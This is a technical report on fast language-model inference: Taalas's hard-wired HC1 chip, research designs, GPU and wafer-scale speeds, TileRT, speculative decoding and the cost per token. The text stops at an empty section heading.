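A factory builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above, and prints each layer through its own mask. In mask ROM, the pattern of these layers sets the value each memory cell holds. The chip can read the values but never change them. The HC1 holds its weights in this kind of memory and does the multiplication in the same place, so the weights never travel to a separate arithmetic unit.

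Ljubisa Bajic, who co-founded and runs Taalas, said in an interview for The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and also do the multiplication for it, in a fully digital circuit. The HC1's weights take 3 or 6 bits, so the four-bit figure presumably describes the next generation.

Taalas keeps its method secret, but there is a simple way to get a similar result. A four-bit weight can have only 16 values. A layer multiplies each incoming number by thousands of weights, so a small circuit could calculate all 16 possible products of that number once and put each on its own wire. Each weight then needs only one transistor, which the factory connects to the wire carrying the right product. That connection stores the weight, and thousands of weights share the same multiplying circuit.

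The transistor count shows how much space this saves. Taalas's HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 mm² of silicon, close to the 858 mm² limit for an ordinary chip. It holds 8 billion weights, so it has about 6.6 transistors per weight, including those used for writable memory and control circuits. An SRAM cell normally needs six transistors to store a single bit. Storing 8 billion four-bit weights in SRAM would therefore take 192 billion transistors, more than three times as many as the HC1 has, without counting any for arithmetic. Even if every weight took only 3 bits, the HC1 would hold about 3.7 MB of weights per mm². Cerebras' wafer holds just under 1 MB of SRAM per mm², even though it is made with a newer process (5 nanometres, compared with 6 for the HC1).

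Taalas changes only two of the chip's masks for each new model, according to an EE Times article quoted in the forum thread *An ASIC is custom silicon, no?*. Changing these masks can alter both the model's weights and the path that data takes through the chip. The article compares the method to the "structured ASICs" of the early 2000s, partly finished chips that customers adapted by changing only the wiring between ready-made blocks. Taalas says it needs two months to get from a new model to working cards.

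The HC1 does have some SRAM, which holds the KV cache and any LoRA adapters. A LoRA adapter adjusts a frozen table of weights W by adding the product of two much thinner tables, A and B:

output = W × input + B × (A × input)

Llama 3.1 8B works with lists of 4,096 numbers, so a square table that turns one such list into another has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of width 16 for this table needs 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. An operator can use adapters to teach the model a task or style without a new chip, but adapters won't give an 8-billion-weight model the abilities of a much larger one. They also take up SRAM that the KV cache could use.

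### How the chip reaches its speed

At 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 takes about 59 microseconds per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which leaves about 1.8 microseconds per layer. Launching a single matrix multiplication on an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds, so a GPU that launches its kernels one by one can't reach this speed, however fast its memory is.

The HC1 doesn't need an unusual amount of arithmetic. With two operations for each of its 8 billion weights, it needs

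16 billion × 17,000 = 272 trillion operations per second

An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, with more precise numbers. But at 4 bits per weight, a chip that read the weights from memory for every token would need a bandwidth of 68 TB per second, 8.5 times that of a B200.

Fast memory explains the HC1's speed advantage over a GPU better than its advantage over Cerebras' wafer. The wafer has far more than 68 TB/s of bandwidth but runs this model at roughly a ninth of the HC1's speed. The wafer's cores follow instructions and pass data over a general-purpose network, while the HC1's data flows along a path laid out for one model. This probably accounts for much of the difference, but Cerebras also shares its wafers among customers, so each customer gets slower output.

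### Who measured the speed

*The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic's announcement of the chip, compares it with five other systems running the same model, using prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. The B200's speed in the table comes from ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*, and the other competing systems' speeds come from heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

| System | Tokens per second for one user | Source of the measurement | HC1's advantage |
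|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | Taalas | |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis | 9× |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis | 19× |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis | 28× |
| Nvidia B200 | 594 | Taalas | 29× |
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | Nvidia's baseline figures | 74× |

The comparison is uneven because Taalas ran the HC1 in its own laboratory, while Artificial Analysis measures the services that companies sell. The GPU figures also look low. Taneja and colleagues, whose tests the first section described, got about 366 tokens per second for this model from one H200 and about 700 from eight. Their single-H200 result reduces the HC1's advantage over that GPU from 74 times to 46 times.

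Even so, the HC1's claimed speed is more than eight times the maximum that a single B200's memory would allow at 4 bits, so a fairer test would shrink the HC1's lead but not eliminate it.

Taalas also put the chip behind a public chatbot called Jimmy. heise online measured almost 16,000 tokens per second in a test, but noted that no third party had yet published independent measurements. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* gives a range of 14,357 to 16,960 tokens per second depending on conditions, and reports that the chip wrote a month-by-month history of the Second World War in 0.138 seconds, which is about 2,000 tokens at those speeds. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, decided not to post a video of the demo because it would have looked more like a screenshot. These trials can't establish an exact speed, but they make it very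 unlikely that Taalas's claimed speed is off by a large factor.

Bajic told The Next Platform that an HC1 card draws about 200 watts. A server with ten cards draws 2.5 kW, a tenth of what a single Cerebras wafer needs, and ordinary air cooling is enough for it.

### What the small weights cost in quality

The HC1 stores some weights in 3 bits and others in 6, and Bajic admits that this makes the model somewhat worse than the same model on a GPU. He writes that the industry had not yet settled on standard formats for numbers with so few bits when Taalas began the design, so the company used its own. Taalas's second-generation chips will use a standard 4-bit format.

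The loss may be larger than his wording suggests. The Kaitchup's newsletter article *Taalas HC1* says the compression is very aggressive for this model and clearly affects quality. Its author, who worked for Taalas as a contractor on evaluation and quantization, considers this the easy part to fix in later chips. Neither source gives benchmark scores, so it's hard to judge how much worse the hard-wired Llama is.

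This also affects the speed comparison, because the HC1 runs a slightly worse model than any rival that stores its weights in more bits. If the answers are too poor, an operator can reload the weights at higher precision on a programmable chip, but a hard-wired chip's precision is fixed once the factory has made the masks.

### What hard-wiring leaves in place

The KV cache changes with every token, so it can't go into ROM. Using the formula from the first section, the cache for Llama 3.1 8B grows at 16 bits per number by

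2 × 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

A 1,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer, as in Taalas's test, therefore ends with a cache of 262 MB. At six transistors per bit, holding this in SRAM takes 12.6 billion transistors, nearly a quarter of the HC1's 53 billion. If Taalas used all of the chip's transistors for SRAM and left none for the weights, the chip could hold the cache for about 8,400 tokens.

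Storing the cache in fewer bits saves transistors, but not enough for agents. Even at 4 bits per number, the cache for the median coding-agent request of about 96,000 tokens would need about 150 billion transistors, almost three times as many as the HC1 has. The HC1 is therefore suited to short exchanges, and the 1,000-token test measures it under favorable conditions.

The cache could be moved to memory outside the chip, but that would bring back the traffic that hard-wiring was meant to remove. At 17,000 tokens per second, reading a 262 MB cache for every token takes about 4.5 TB per second, nearly the full memory bandwidth of an H200. A 96,000-token conversation at 16 bits has a 12.6 GB cache, so a hard-wired chip with a B200's memory attached could generate at most about 640 tokens per second. Newer models with heavily compressed caches would do much better. EE Times reports that Taalas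 may move the SRAM to a separate chip in later generations, which would leave more room for weights but require a very fast link between the two chips.

Attention also needs ordinary multipliers, which accept two changing numbers. The one-transistor multiplication works because one of its two numbers, the weight, never changes. In attention, the chip multiplies a query from the newest token by the keys of all earlier tokens, and it computes both the query and the keys while it runs.

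Short conversations need few of these attention multiplications. For each new token, Llama 3.1 8B does about 262,000 of them per earlier token in the conversation. With 2,000 earlier tokens, that comes to about 0.5 billion, compared with 8 billion multiplications for the weights. The two are equal at about 30,000 earlier tokens, and at 96,000, attention needs three times as many multiplications as the weights do. Hard-wiring therefore speeds up a smaller share of the work as the conversation gets longer.

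### Research designs

Academic researchers have worked on the same idea. The design with the most ambitious claims, described in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), would hard-wire OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, a model 15 times larger than the HC1's. The main obstacle is the cost of masks. A model this large needs many chips, each with different weights, and the simplest approach would require a complete set of masks for each chip. The paper estimates that these would cost over $6 billion in total.

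Its solution, called Metal-Embedding, encodes the weights in the routes of the metal wires instead of in cells in the silicon. Wires can run through many layers above the transistors, so the weights can be stacked in three dimensions, and the paper claims 15 times the density of the straightforward approach. In addition, 60 of the 70 mask layers are the same on every chip, including all those printed with extreme ultraviolet light, which need the most expensive masks. Together, these changes cut the mask cost by a factor of 112, to roughly $54 million. The higher density reduces the number of different chips by a factor of 15, so sharing masks presumably accounts for the remaining factor of about 7.5.

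The paper also claims 5,555 times the throughput of an H100, but the researchers simulated this result and have not manufactured the chip. The ratio also depends heavily on how the GPU is set up. In the ideal case from the first section, a GPU produces about 150 times as many tokens with a full batch as with one request. The mask argument is more useful than the speed claim because it applies to any hard-wired model that is too big for one chip.

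Other proposals make different compromises. BitROM stores two weights in a single transistor by using models whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. A model has to be trained for such weights to work well, so this method can't be used for every existing model. The Immutable Tensor Architecture puts only the weights on its chip and leaves the KV cache to the processor of the computer around it. This keeps the chip simple, but the cache traffic has to use slower memory. Physical foundation models, a more distant prospect, would use a physical process, such as light passing through a specially structured material, to carry out a fixed model's calculation without digital circuits. None of these designs is close to a product, and their performance figures come from simulations or estimates.

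### Chips needed for a large model

The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion:

1,600 billion ÷ 8 billion = 200 chips

Taalas says its next platform, the HC2, will hold about 20 billion weights per chip, which would reduce the number of chips to 80. The table compares this with the programmable chips from the previous section, which I assume store each weight in 4 bits. The comparison leaves out the KV cache.

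| Chip | Weights per chip | Chips for 1.6 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 576 billion | 3 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 88 billion | 19 |
| Taalas HC2 (planned) | 20 billion | 80 |
| Taalas HC1 | 8 billion | 200 |
| Groq 3 | 1 billion | 1,600 |

Two hundred HC1s would use less than a fifth as much silicon as the 19 wafers, and at 2.5 kW per ten cards they would draw about 50 kW, compared with 475 kW for the wafers. But each chip would hold a different part of the model, so the factory would need a separate pair of custom masks for each one, and the operator would need spares of all 200.

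Taalas plans to connect its cards through PCI Express, the standard slots inside a server, and to give each card a consecutive group of the model's layers, as Cerebras does with its wafers. Each token must pass through all the cards in turn, so the delays between cards add up. If each crossing took 5 microseconds, as it does between Cerebras' current wafers, 200 crossings would take a millisecond and limit the system to 1,000 tokens per second, even if the chips computed instantly. If each crossing took 1 microsecond, the limit would be 5,000 tokens per second for 200 chips and 12,500 for 80.

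If the model had 60 layers, each would contain about 27 billion weights, too many for one HC1 or even one HC2. Several chips would have to work on each layer at the same time. This would shorten the chain of chips, but they would have to combine their results before the next layer could start. Links between chips will set the speed of a large hard-wired model, much as they do for GPUs and wafers. Its speed advantage over a wafer would then be much smaller than the ninefold gap on Llama 3.1 8B, since SemiAnalysis expected Cerebras' existing system to reach about 2,000 tokens per second on the largest models.

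Taalas has published a more optimistic estimate for DeepSeek R1, an older model with 671 billion weights. According to Zuhair's *This New AI Chipmaker, Taalas, Hard-Wires AI Models Into Silicon*, 30 chips would generate 12,000 tokens per second per user. According to The Kaitchup, this is a simulation. Each chip would have to hold about 22 billion weights, so the simulation must assume the density of the HC2, since the HC1 would need 84 chips. At that speed, a token has 83 microseconds to get through the whole model, or less than 3 microseconds per chip for both computing and passing on the result. The network between Cerebras' wafers takes 5 microseconds for the crossing alone. The simulation therefore depends on considerably faster links, which Taalas has yet to show working at this scale.

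Mixture-of-experts models make hard-wiring less attractive. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, or about 3%. This greatly reduces how much a GPU has to read from memory. A hard-wired chip gains much less because it doesn't read weights from a separate memory, and it still needs silicon for all 1.6 trillion. A conventional model with 49 billion weights would fit on seven HC1s, while V4 Pro would need 200 to do a similar amount of work per token. Most of the circuits in those 200 chips would be idle at any moment unless many other requests were using them.

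Higher density is the most direct way to reduce the number of chips. The HC2 would increase it 2.5-fold, and moving the SRAM elsewhere could help further. The 15-fold gain from Metal-Embedding can't be multiplied by these gains, because the paper measures it against a simple form of hard-wiring that Taalas has already improved on. Fitting V4 Pro on a single chip would take 200 times the HC1's density, which neither Taalas's plans nor the academic designs come near. For the next few years, a hard-wired model will be either small or spread across dozens of chips.

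### The models Taalas promised

In his February 2026 announcement, Bajic promised two more models. A mid-sized reasoning model, still on the HC1 platform, was due in Taalas's labs in spring and in its public service soon after. A frontier model, meaning one close to the best available, would follow on the HC2 in winter. The Next Platform described the plans slightly differently, with a 20-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on one chip by summer and a frontier model, perhaps Llama or DeepSeek, running across several cards by the end of the year. Meta never released a 20-billion-weight Llama 3.1.

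The mid-sized model seems to be late. In August, Slashdot's *AMD Buys AI Chip Startup Taalas* still said that Taalas's chip supported the small Llama and that chips for larger models were in development. The same month, SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* called the HC1 a test chip and gave 20 billion weights as the HC2's target. Taalas may have had the reasoning model running in its laboratory by then, but there is no sign it had reached customers.

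The frontier model's winter date now depends on AMD, which completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료*). AMD intends to use the technology alongside its Instinct GPUs. The pairing could work well because the GPUs have room for large models and long KV caches, while a small model hard-wired into a chip could draft tokens for them to check, as Nvidia suggests doing with Groq's chips. But AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026).

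## How fast are today's models, and do they need special chips?

Hard-wired chips so far run only a small model, so the options for running a large model quickly are GPUs and the SRAM chips from Cerebras and Groq. In mid-2026 the leading closed-weight models wrote roughly 40 to 70 tokens per second in standard service. Fast modes, which run the same models at a higher price, wrote 70 to 150. OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, which uses Cerebras' wafers, writes up to 750. Ordinary GPUs have reached 494 tokens per second on a large open model, but only with specialised software and eight GPUs serving a single request. Speeds in the thousands still require a special chip for all but small models.

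### Fast modes for closed models

A provider can create a fast mode on the GPUs it already has by putting fewer requests in each batch. In one InferenceX configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, raising per-user speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each GPU's throughput by a factor of about 30, from about 5,900 to 200.

Customers can't see the batch size, so they can't easily tell when a provider changes it. Anthropic advertised the fast mode of Opus 4.6 as 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode. Xie and colleagues checked this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers and records their speeds. The standard mode ran at about 40 tokens per second. The fast mode initially matched the claim, at over 100, but by May 2026 it had fallen to about 70, or 1.75 times the standard speed. Larger batches would explain the drop,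 but Anthropic may also have moved the service to other hardware.

OpenAI's fast mode sped up over the same year. In May, OpenAI's *Speed*, a help page for its coding agent Codex, listed fast mode at 1.5 times the normal speed for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. On July 30, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, the company raised this to as much as 2.5 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest leading model at the time. According to a later announcement, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), Ultrafast runs the same model at up to 750 tokens per second, or up to 14 times the standard speed. Dividing 750 by 14 gives a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, so fast mode would reach at most about 134.

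The speed OpenAI guarantees is lower. *Fast mode for API Customers* sets a 99% target of more than 80 tokens per second for Sol, about 1.5 times the standard speed. The target is 70 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI charges less for Terra and Luna, so both are probably smaller than Sol, yet Terra's target is lower than Sol's. The speed a provider offers depends on how it loads its hardware as well as on what the hardware can do.

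Ultrafast, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026 for a small group of customers, is the clearest case of a leading model running commercially on special chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), published by Cerebras, reports that it was 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.8, based on speeds that Artificial Analysis measured for the Anthropic models. Those ratios imply about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8 in fast mode.

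Cerebras' own tests of whole tasks show smaller gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, Sol on Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes. That is 7 times faster rather than 11, though the two models may have written different amounts of text. A cleaner comparison uses Sol in both modes on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office and professional tasks. Ultrafast finished them 5.6 times faster than standard Sol, not 14 times. If Ultrafast did write 14 times as fast, then writing tokens took up about 88% of the original time, and the remaining 12% did not speed up.

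OpenAI has since extended the mode to newer models. It added the mode for GPT-6.1 Sol on October 8, and its documentation lists it for GPT-6 Astra too. According to Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026), Cerebras' chief executive said in November that demand for Ultrafast far exceeded capacity, which had led to usage limits. The same report says that Ultrafast runs only partly on Cerebras chips.

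### Measured speeds in 2026

Providers can run the same open model at speeds that differ several-fold. The software and AI blogger Alderson compared the companies that sold Z.ai's GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter in mid-2026. The slowest generated fewer than 30 tokens per second and the fastest 129. Each provider chose its own hardware, batch size and price, so these speeds are weak evidence of how fast the model can run.

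Some of the speeds for Cerebras and Groq chips come from weak sources. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) reports up to 3,431 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on Groq hardware and gives Cerebras' own claim of 2,100 to 2,500 for Llama 3.3 70B. SnipVote's *Qwen 3.8 27B available on Cerebras at 1500 tokens/s* (2026) repeats a figure from Cerebras' documentation. The speed of GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that OpenAI runs on Cerebras chips, comes from DataFunTalk's *OpenAI’s Rapid Sprint*. These four figures are best read as sellers' claims for good conditions.

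| Model | Service or hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Date (2026) | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small and mid-sized open models** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One Nvidia H200 GPU | 366 | | Independent: Taneja and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | February | Vendor: Taalas |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Cerebras | 1,500 | September | Vendor, via SnipVote |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq LPX | up to 3,431 | October | Unverified, via Hart |
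| Llama 3.3 70B | Cerebras | 2,100–2,500 | October | Vendor, via Hart |
| **Large open models** | | | | |
| GLM-5.2 | Providers on OpenRouter | under 30 to 129 | Mid-year | Independent: OpenRouter, via Alderson |
| GLM-5.1 | Nvidia GPUs, conventional software | 256 | August | Independent: InferenceX |
| GLM-5.1 | Eight B200 GPUs, TileRT software | 494 | August | Independent: InferenceX |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | May | Independent: Artificial Analysis |
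| **Closed models** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | about 40 | May | Independent: OpenRouter, via Xie and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fast | about 70, earlier over 100 | May | Independent: OpenRouter, via Xie and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | Standard | about 68 | August | Artificial Analysis, worked out from a ratio in Er |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fast | about 150 | August | Artificial Analysis, worked out from a ratio in Er |
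| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | about 54 | August | Vendor, worked out from OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Fast | over 80 guaranteed | August | Vendor: OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ultrafast | up to 750 | August | Vendor: OpenAI |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,000 | By May | Vendor, via DataFunTalk |

Newer closed models than those in the table had come out by late 2026. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of Artificial Analysis' model capability ranking.

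### How speed falls as models grow

OpenAI's laboratory runs, described in the section on programmable chips, give the cleanest comparison across model sizes because each chip served one request at a time. DeepSeek R1 ran about a third as fast as the much smaller GPT-OSS 120B on Nvidia's Blackwell systems, and about half as fast on Jalapeño. Kimi K2.5 is larger still, but neither system ran it noticeably slower than R1. All three are mixture-of-experts models, so their total size is a poor guide to their speed.

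On Cerebras' wafers, model size affects speed even less, and a bigger model mainly requires more wafers. Kimi K2.6 has 37 times as many weights as Qwen 3.8 27B and runs about a third slower. Smaller models aren't always faster, since Artificial Analysis measured Llama 3.1 8B at 1,936 tokens per second on Cerebras, below the company's claim for the 70-billion-weight Llama. Memory bandwidth doesn't limit the wafer at these speeds, so software and the load on the service have more influence.

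### TileRT's single program

The best GPU speed figures for large models come from TileRT, which replaces the thousands of kernel launches in a conventional engine with a single program. Its compiler plans the whole decode phase for one model in advance. The server's CPU launches the program once, and the program stays on the GPUs for the entire answer.

Nvidia already offers a partial remedy, CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernel launches and replay it with one command. Shan and colleagues explain that this isn't enough because the kernels in a graph are still separate. The chip clears its fast on-chip memory between kernels, so it still needs slow HBM accesses. TileRT's program has no boundaries between kernels, so results pass through the chip's registers and caches, which eliminates most of those accesses.

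TileRT also overlaps work that GPUs normally do in turn. A conventional kernel loads data, waits until all of it has arrived, computes, and waits again. TileRT cuts the work into small tiles and gives different groups of threads different jobs. One group fetches the data for the next tile while another computes the current one. A third exchanges finished results with the other GPUs during the computation instead of after it.

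The GPUs also specialise. Usually all eight run the same program on different slices of the model, which suits large multiplications but not small steps that need information from the whole system. In GLM-5.1's attention layers, one such step selects which earlier tokens to attend to. If every GPU took part, they would repeat work and wait for each other, so TileRT assigns the selection to one GPU and the attention arithmetic to the other seven.

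TileRT handles only decode. A conventional engine, vLLM, processes the prompts on other GPUs (prefill) and produces the first token. A router marks the requests that need speed and sends their KV caches to a TileRT server, while ordinary requests go to a normal pool of GPUs. Both pools share the prefill machines, so a provider can add a fast tier without building a separate service.

Shan and colleagues tested TileRT on GLM-5.1 with InferenceX, using one eight-GPU B200 server, 8-bit weights and answers of about 1,000 tokens. The table compares its speed with the fastest conventional results on Nvidia hardware, in tokens per second for one user.

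| Prompt length | TileRT, 8-bit | Best conventional, 8-bit | Best conventional, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 494 | 136 | 256 |
| 8,000 tokens | 340 | 114 | 181 |

TileRT ran the model at 8 bits and beat even the 4-bit results, although 8-bit weights require reading twice as many bytes. It used only eight GPUs, while the fastest conventional result with long prompts came from a rack that links 72. GLM-5.1 reads about 42 GB per token at 8 bits, so eight B200s could in principle reach about 1,500 tokens per second without speculative decoding, three times TileRT's speed. TileRT doesn't yet support 4-bit weights, which would double that theoretical limit.

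TileRT's weak point is capacity, because each server works on one request at a time and the router holds the next until it finishes. With 8,000-token prompts, a conventional GB300 system running 12 requests at once gave each user 154 tokens per second and processed about 240 tokens per second per GPU, including prompt tokens. TileRT gave its single user 340 tokens per second and processed 160 per GPU. That is more than double the speed for about a third less throughput, but the conventional system can also serve many more users at once by giving each a lower speed, which TileRT can't do.

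Two companies already use TileRT to serve customers: Xiaomi for the UltraSpeed version of its model MiMo V2.5 Pro, and Z.ai for GLM-5.1 HighSpeed. Few others can adopt it quickly, because a change in a model's attention or its routing to experts invalidates much of the compiled schedule. In August 2026 the software supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, apart from Xiaomi's model, which Xiaomi and TileRT engineers developed together. Coding agents can help tune programs that follow known patterns, but Shan and colleagues think that new kinds of optimisation still need human experts.

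Long conversations are the larger uncertainty. TileRT lost nearly a third of its speed when the prompt grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the median prompt in AgentX, the benchmark of real coding-agent sessions, is 140,000 tokens. Nearly all of each new prompt repeats the previous one, so to stay fast, the system must send only the new part of the KV cache to the decode server at each turn. Nobody has yet published a test of whether it can.

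### Speculative decoding and shorter answers

A model normally has to finish one token before starting the next. Speculative decoding gets around this by having a draft model guess several tokens ahead, which a large model then checks in one pass. The large model can check them together because the guessed tokens already exist, like the tokens of a prompt. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token.

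The check can give the text exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone, so the method does not reduce quality. If the draft model gave a token a probability of 80% and the large model gives it 60%, the software keeps the token three-quarters of the time and otherwise draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model made too unlikely. If the large model gives the token a higher probability than the draft model did, the software always keeps it.

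How much time it saves depends on how often the guesses are right. If the draft model proposes k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability p, one pass produces on average

tokens per pass = 1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ

With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, each pass through the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. At 50% it yields only 1.9. Doubling the number of guesses to eight raises the yield at 80% only to 4.3 tokens, because one wrong guess makes all later ones useless. If a pass through the large model takes 10 milliseconds and each guess takes 1, four guesses and a check take 14 milliseconds. That is about 4.2 milliseconds per token instead of 10, so the model writes 2.4 times as fast. Boilerplate code is much easier to guess than an unusual argument, so the same service can run at different speeds on different texts.

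The method works especially well for fast modes. With one request in the batch, a GPU's arithmetic units are nearly idle, so checking five tokens takes barely longer than computing one. When the batch is full, checking guesses that are then rejected uses arithmetic capacity that other users need.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate this, because the five tokens in a check use different experts. If a model uses a thirty-second of its experts per token, five tokens need about 4.7 times as many expert weights as one, by Erdil's formula from the first section. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, reading 4.7 times the weights to produce 3.4 tokens would make the model slower. On real GPUs, though, launches and exchanges take up much of a small-batch pass, and they happen once per pass however many tokens it checks, so drafting can still help. GLM-5.1 also has built-in multi-token prediction,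 in which the model drafts its own next tokens, and the fastest conventional results in the long-prompt test used it.

The time a task takes depends on the number of tokens as well as the speed, so another way to finish sooner is to write fewer of them. The essayist Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, starts from a demonstration in which Cerebras' hardware ran Llama 70B at 1,500 tokens per second and completed a task in 1.5 seconds. He proposes shorter reasoning, programming languages that need fewer tokens, a larger vocabulary, and models trained to skip layers on easy tokens. With faster and more specialised hardware as well, he would not be surprised if the same task took 10 milliseconds. This 150-fold gain assumes the improvements combine well, which nobody has shown, and several could make the answers worse.

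### Are GPUs with a fast tier enough?

Shan and colleagues make a strong case for using GPUs that a provider already owns. Xiaomi and Z.ai added a fast tier without buying a new kind of chip. If demand for speed falls at night, the same GPUs can go back to serving large batches. SRAM chips are less flexible, so a company that misjudges how many to buy either leaves expensive machines idle or turns away its best-paying customers.

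GPUs are also getting faster. Alderson expects the HBM4 memory in Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's next GPUs to at least double output speed, and thinks good models could run at over 500 tokens per second at reasonable prices in 2027. Jalapeño, which uses the same type of memory, has already reached 700 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1 in OpenAI's laboratory. Alderson also doubts that demand for speed will keep growing much beyond these levels, since agents spend part of their time running other programs and waiting for people.

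The argument for SRAM is clearest for a conventional model, which reads all its weights for every token. Llama 3.3 70B takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per weight, so eight B200s could produce at most about 1,830 tokens per second without speculative decoding, and real software is far slower. Cerebras claims 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per second for this model. Shan and colleagues conclude that no eight-GPU server can match Cerebras's wafers on it, whatever software the server runs. Speculative decoding weakens that conclusion a little because it produces more tokens each time the weights are read, but operators can use it on SRAM chips too.

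The argument for special chips is much weaker for the largest mixture-of-experts models. The memory ceiling for GLM-5 on eight B200s is about 3,050 tokens per second at 4 bits, well above any speed Cerebras has sold for a model of that size. Delays limit speed on both kinds of hardware, so better software can narrow the gap. Cerebras' 981 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6 is only twice TileRT's best result on GLM-5.1. But the models differ, and Cerebras reached its speed while serving paying customers, whereas TileRT used a whole server for one short conversation. The wafers' advantage on large models may therefore lie more in serving several users quickly at once than in the top speed for one.

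Companies with access to both GPUs and specialized chips are offering both. OpenAI sells a fast mode with a 2.5-fold speedup as well as Ultrafast, and demand for Ultrafast exceeds what OpenAI can supply. Even Nvidia, which has the most to gain if GPUs are enough, sells Groq racks and works with Cerebras on what Nvidia calls the premium range of the market. The two companies plan to pair Nvidia's Rubin racks with Cerebras's CS-4 and its successor, the CS-5, in 2027.

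## What does a faster token cost?

Fast tokens cost more than slow ones because fewer requests share each chip. In one example from SemiAnalysis's benchmark, tokens that arrive ten times faster cost about 30 times as much to produce on the same hardware. Anthropic charged six times its standard price for its first fast mode in February 2026, and twice the standard price for a later one. Models of any given ability have become cheaper, though estimates of the annual price drop range from about 40% to a factor of 13. The price of a finished task doesn't always fall, because newer models often use many more tokens per task.

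### From throughput to cost per token

A GPU costs its operator about the same per hour whether it serves one request or 200. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many tokens the GPU produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = price per GPU-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second per GPU)

Xie and colleagues equate about $1 million of hardware with 16 Nvidia GPUs and their servers, or $62,500 per GPU. Over four years of continuous use this comes to $1.78 an hour. Electricity, buildings, staff and financing add to it, so $3 an hour is a reasonable assumption. In the example from Shan and colleagues in the previous section, a GPU's throughput falls from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. At the two speeds, 25 and 260 tokens per second per user, the costs per million tokens are then

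3 × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × 5,900) ≈ $0.14

3 × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × 200) ≈ $4.17

The second figure is almost 30 times the first, and this ratio would be the same at any hourly price. InferenceX sometimes counts prompt tokens in its throughput. If it does here, each output token costs more than stated, but the ratio should change little.

Each doubling of speed multiplies the cost by about 2.7 on average over this range. The real curve is flatter at low speeds and much steeper near the top, so a provider can offer a modest speed-up at little extra cost. The formula assumes that the GPU is always busy, and a GPU that sits idle half the time doubles the cost of each token. This is a bigger problem for fast tiers, because an operator can fill quiet hours on a slow tier with non-urgent work.

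New hardware lowers the cost of fast tokens more than that of slow ones. According to Xie and colleagues, Nvidia's GB300 racks have 20 times the throughput of the older H100s at 40 tokens per second per user and 100 times at 120. Software can help too. Shan and colleagues report that TileRT, the single-program engine from the previous section, runs up to twice as fast as conventional software at the same cost per output token. Its eight GPUs cost $24 an hour and generate about 1.8 million tokens an hour at its top speed of 494 tokens per second. That comes to $13.50 per million tokens, excluding the cost of the GPUs that process the prompt.

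Xie and colleagues treat one Cerebras wafer system as comparable in cost to the 16 GPUs, or roughly $48 an hour at the same rate. The 24 systems in their DeepSeek V4 example would then cost $1,152 an hour. If the systems wrote 2,000 tokens per second for each request, the speed SemiAnalysis expected for the largest models, a single request would receive 7.2 million tokens an hour, at $160 per million. With 24 requests in progress, one on each wafer, the cost would fall to about $6.70 per million, so the wafers are a poor choice for an operator who can't keep them full. When full, they could write nearly eight times as fast as the GPU in the example above for about 1.6 times the cost per token, although the models may differ in size.

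### What providers charge for speed

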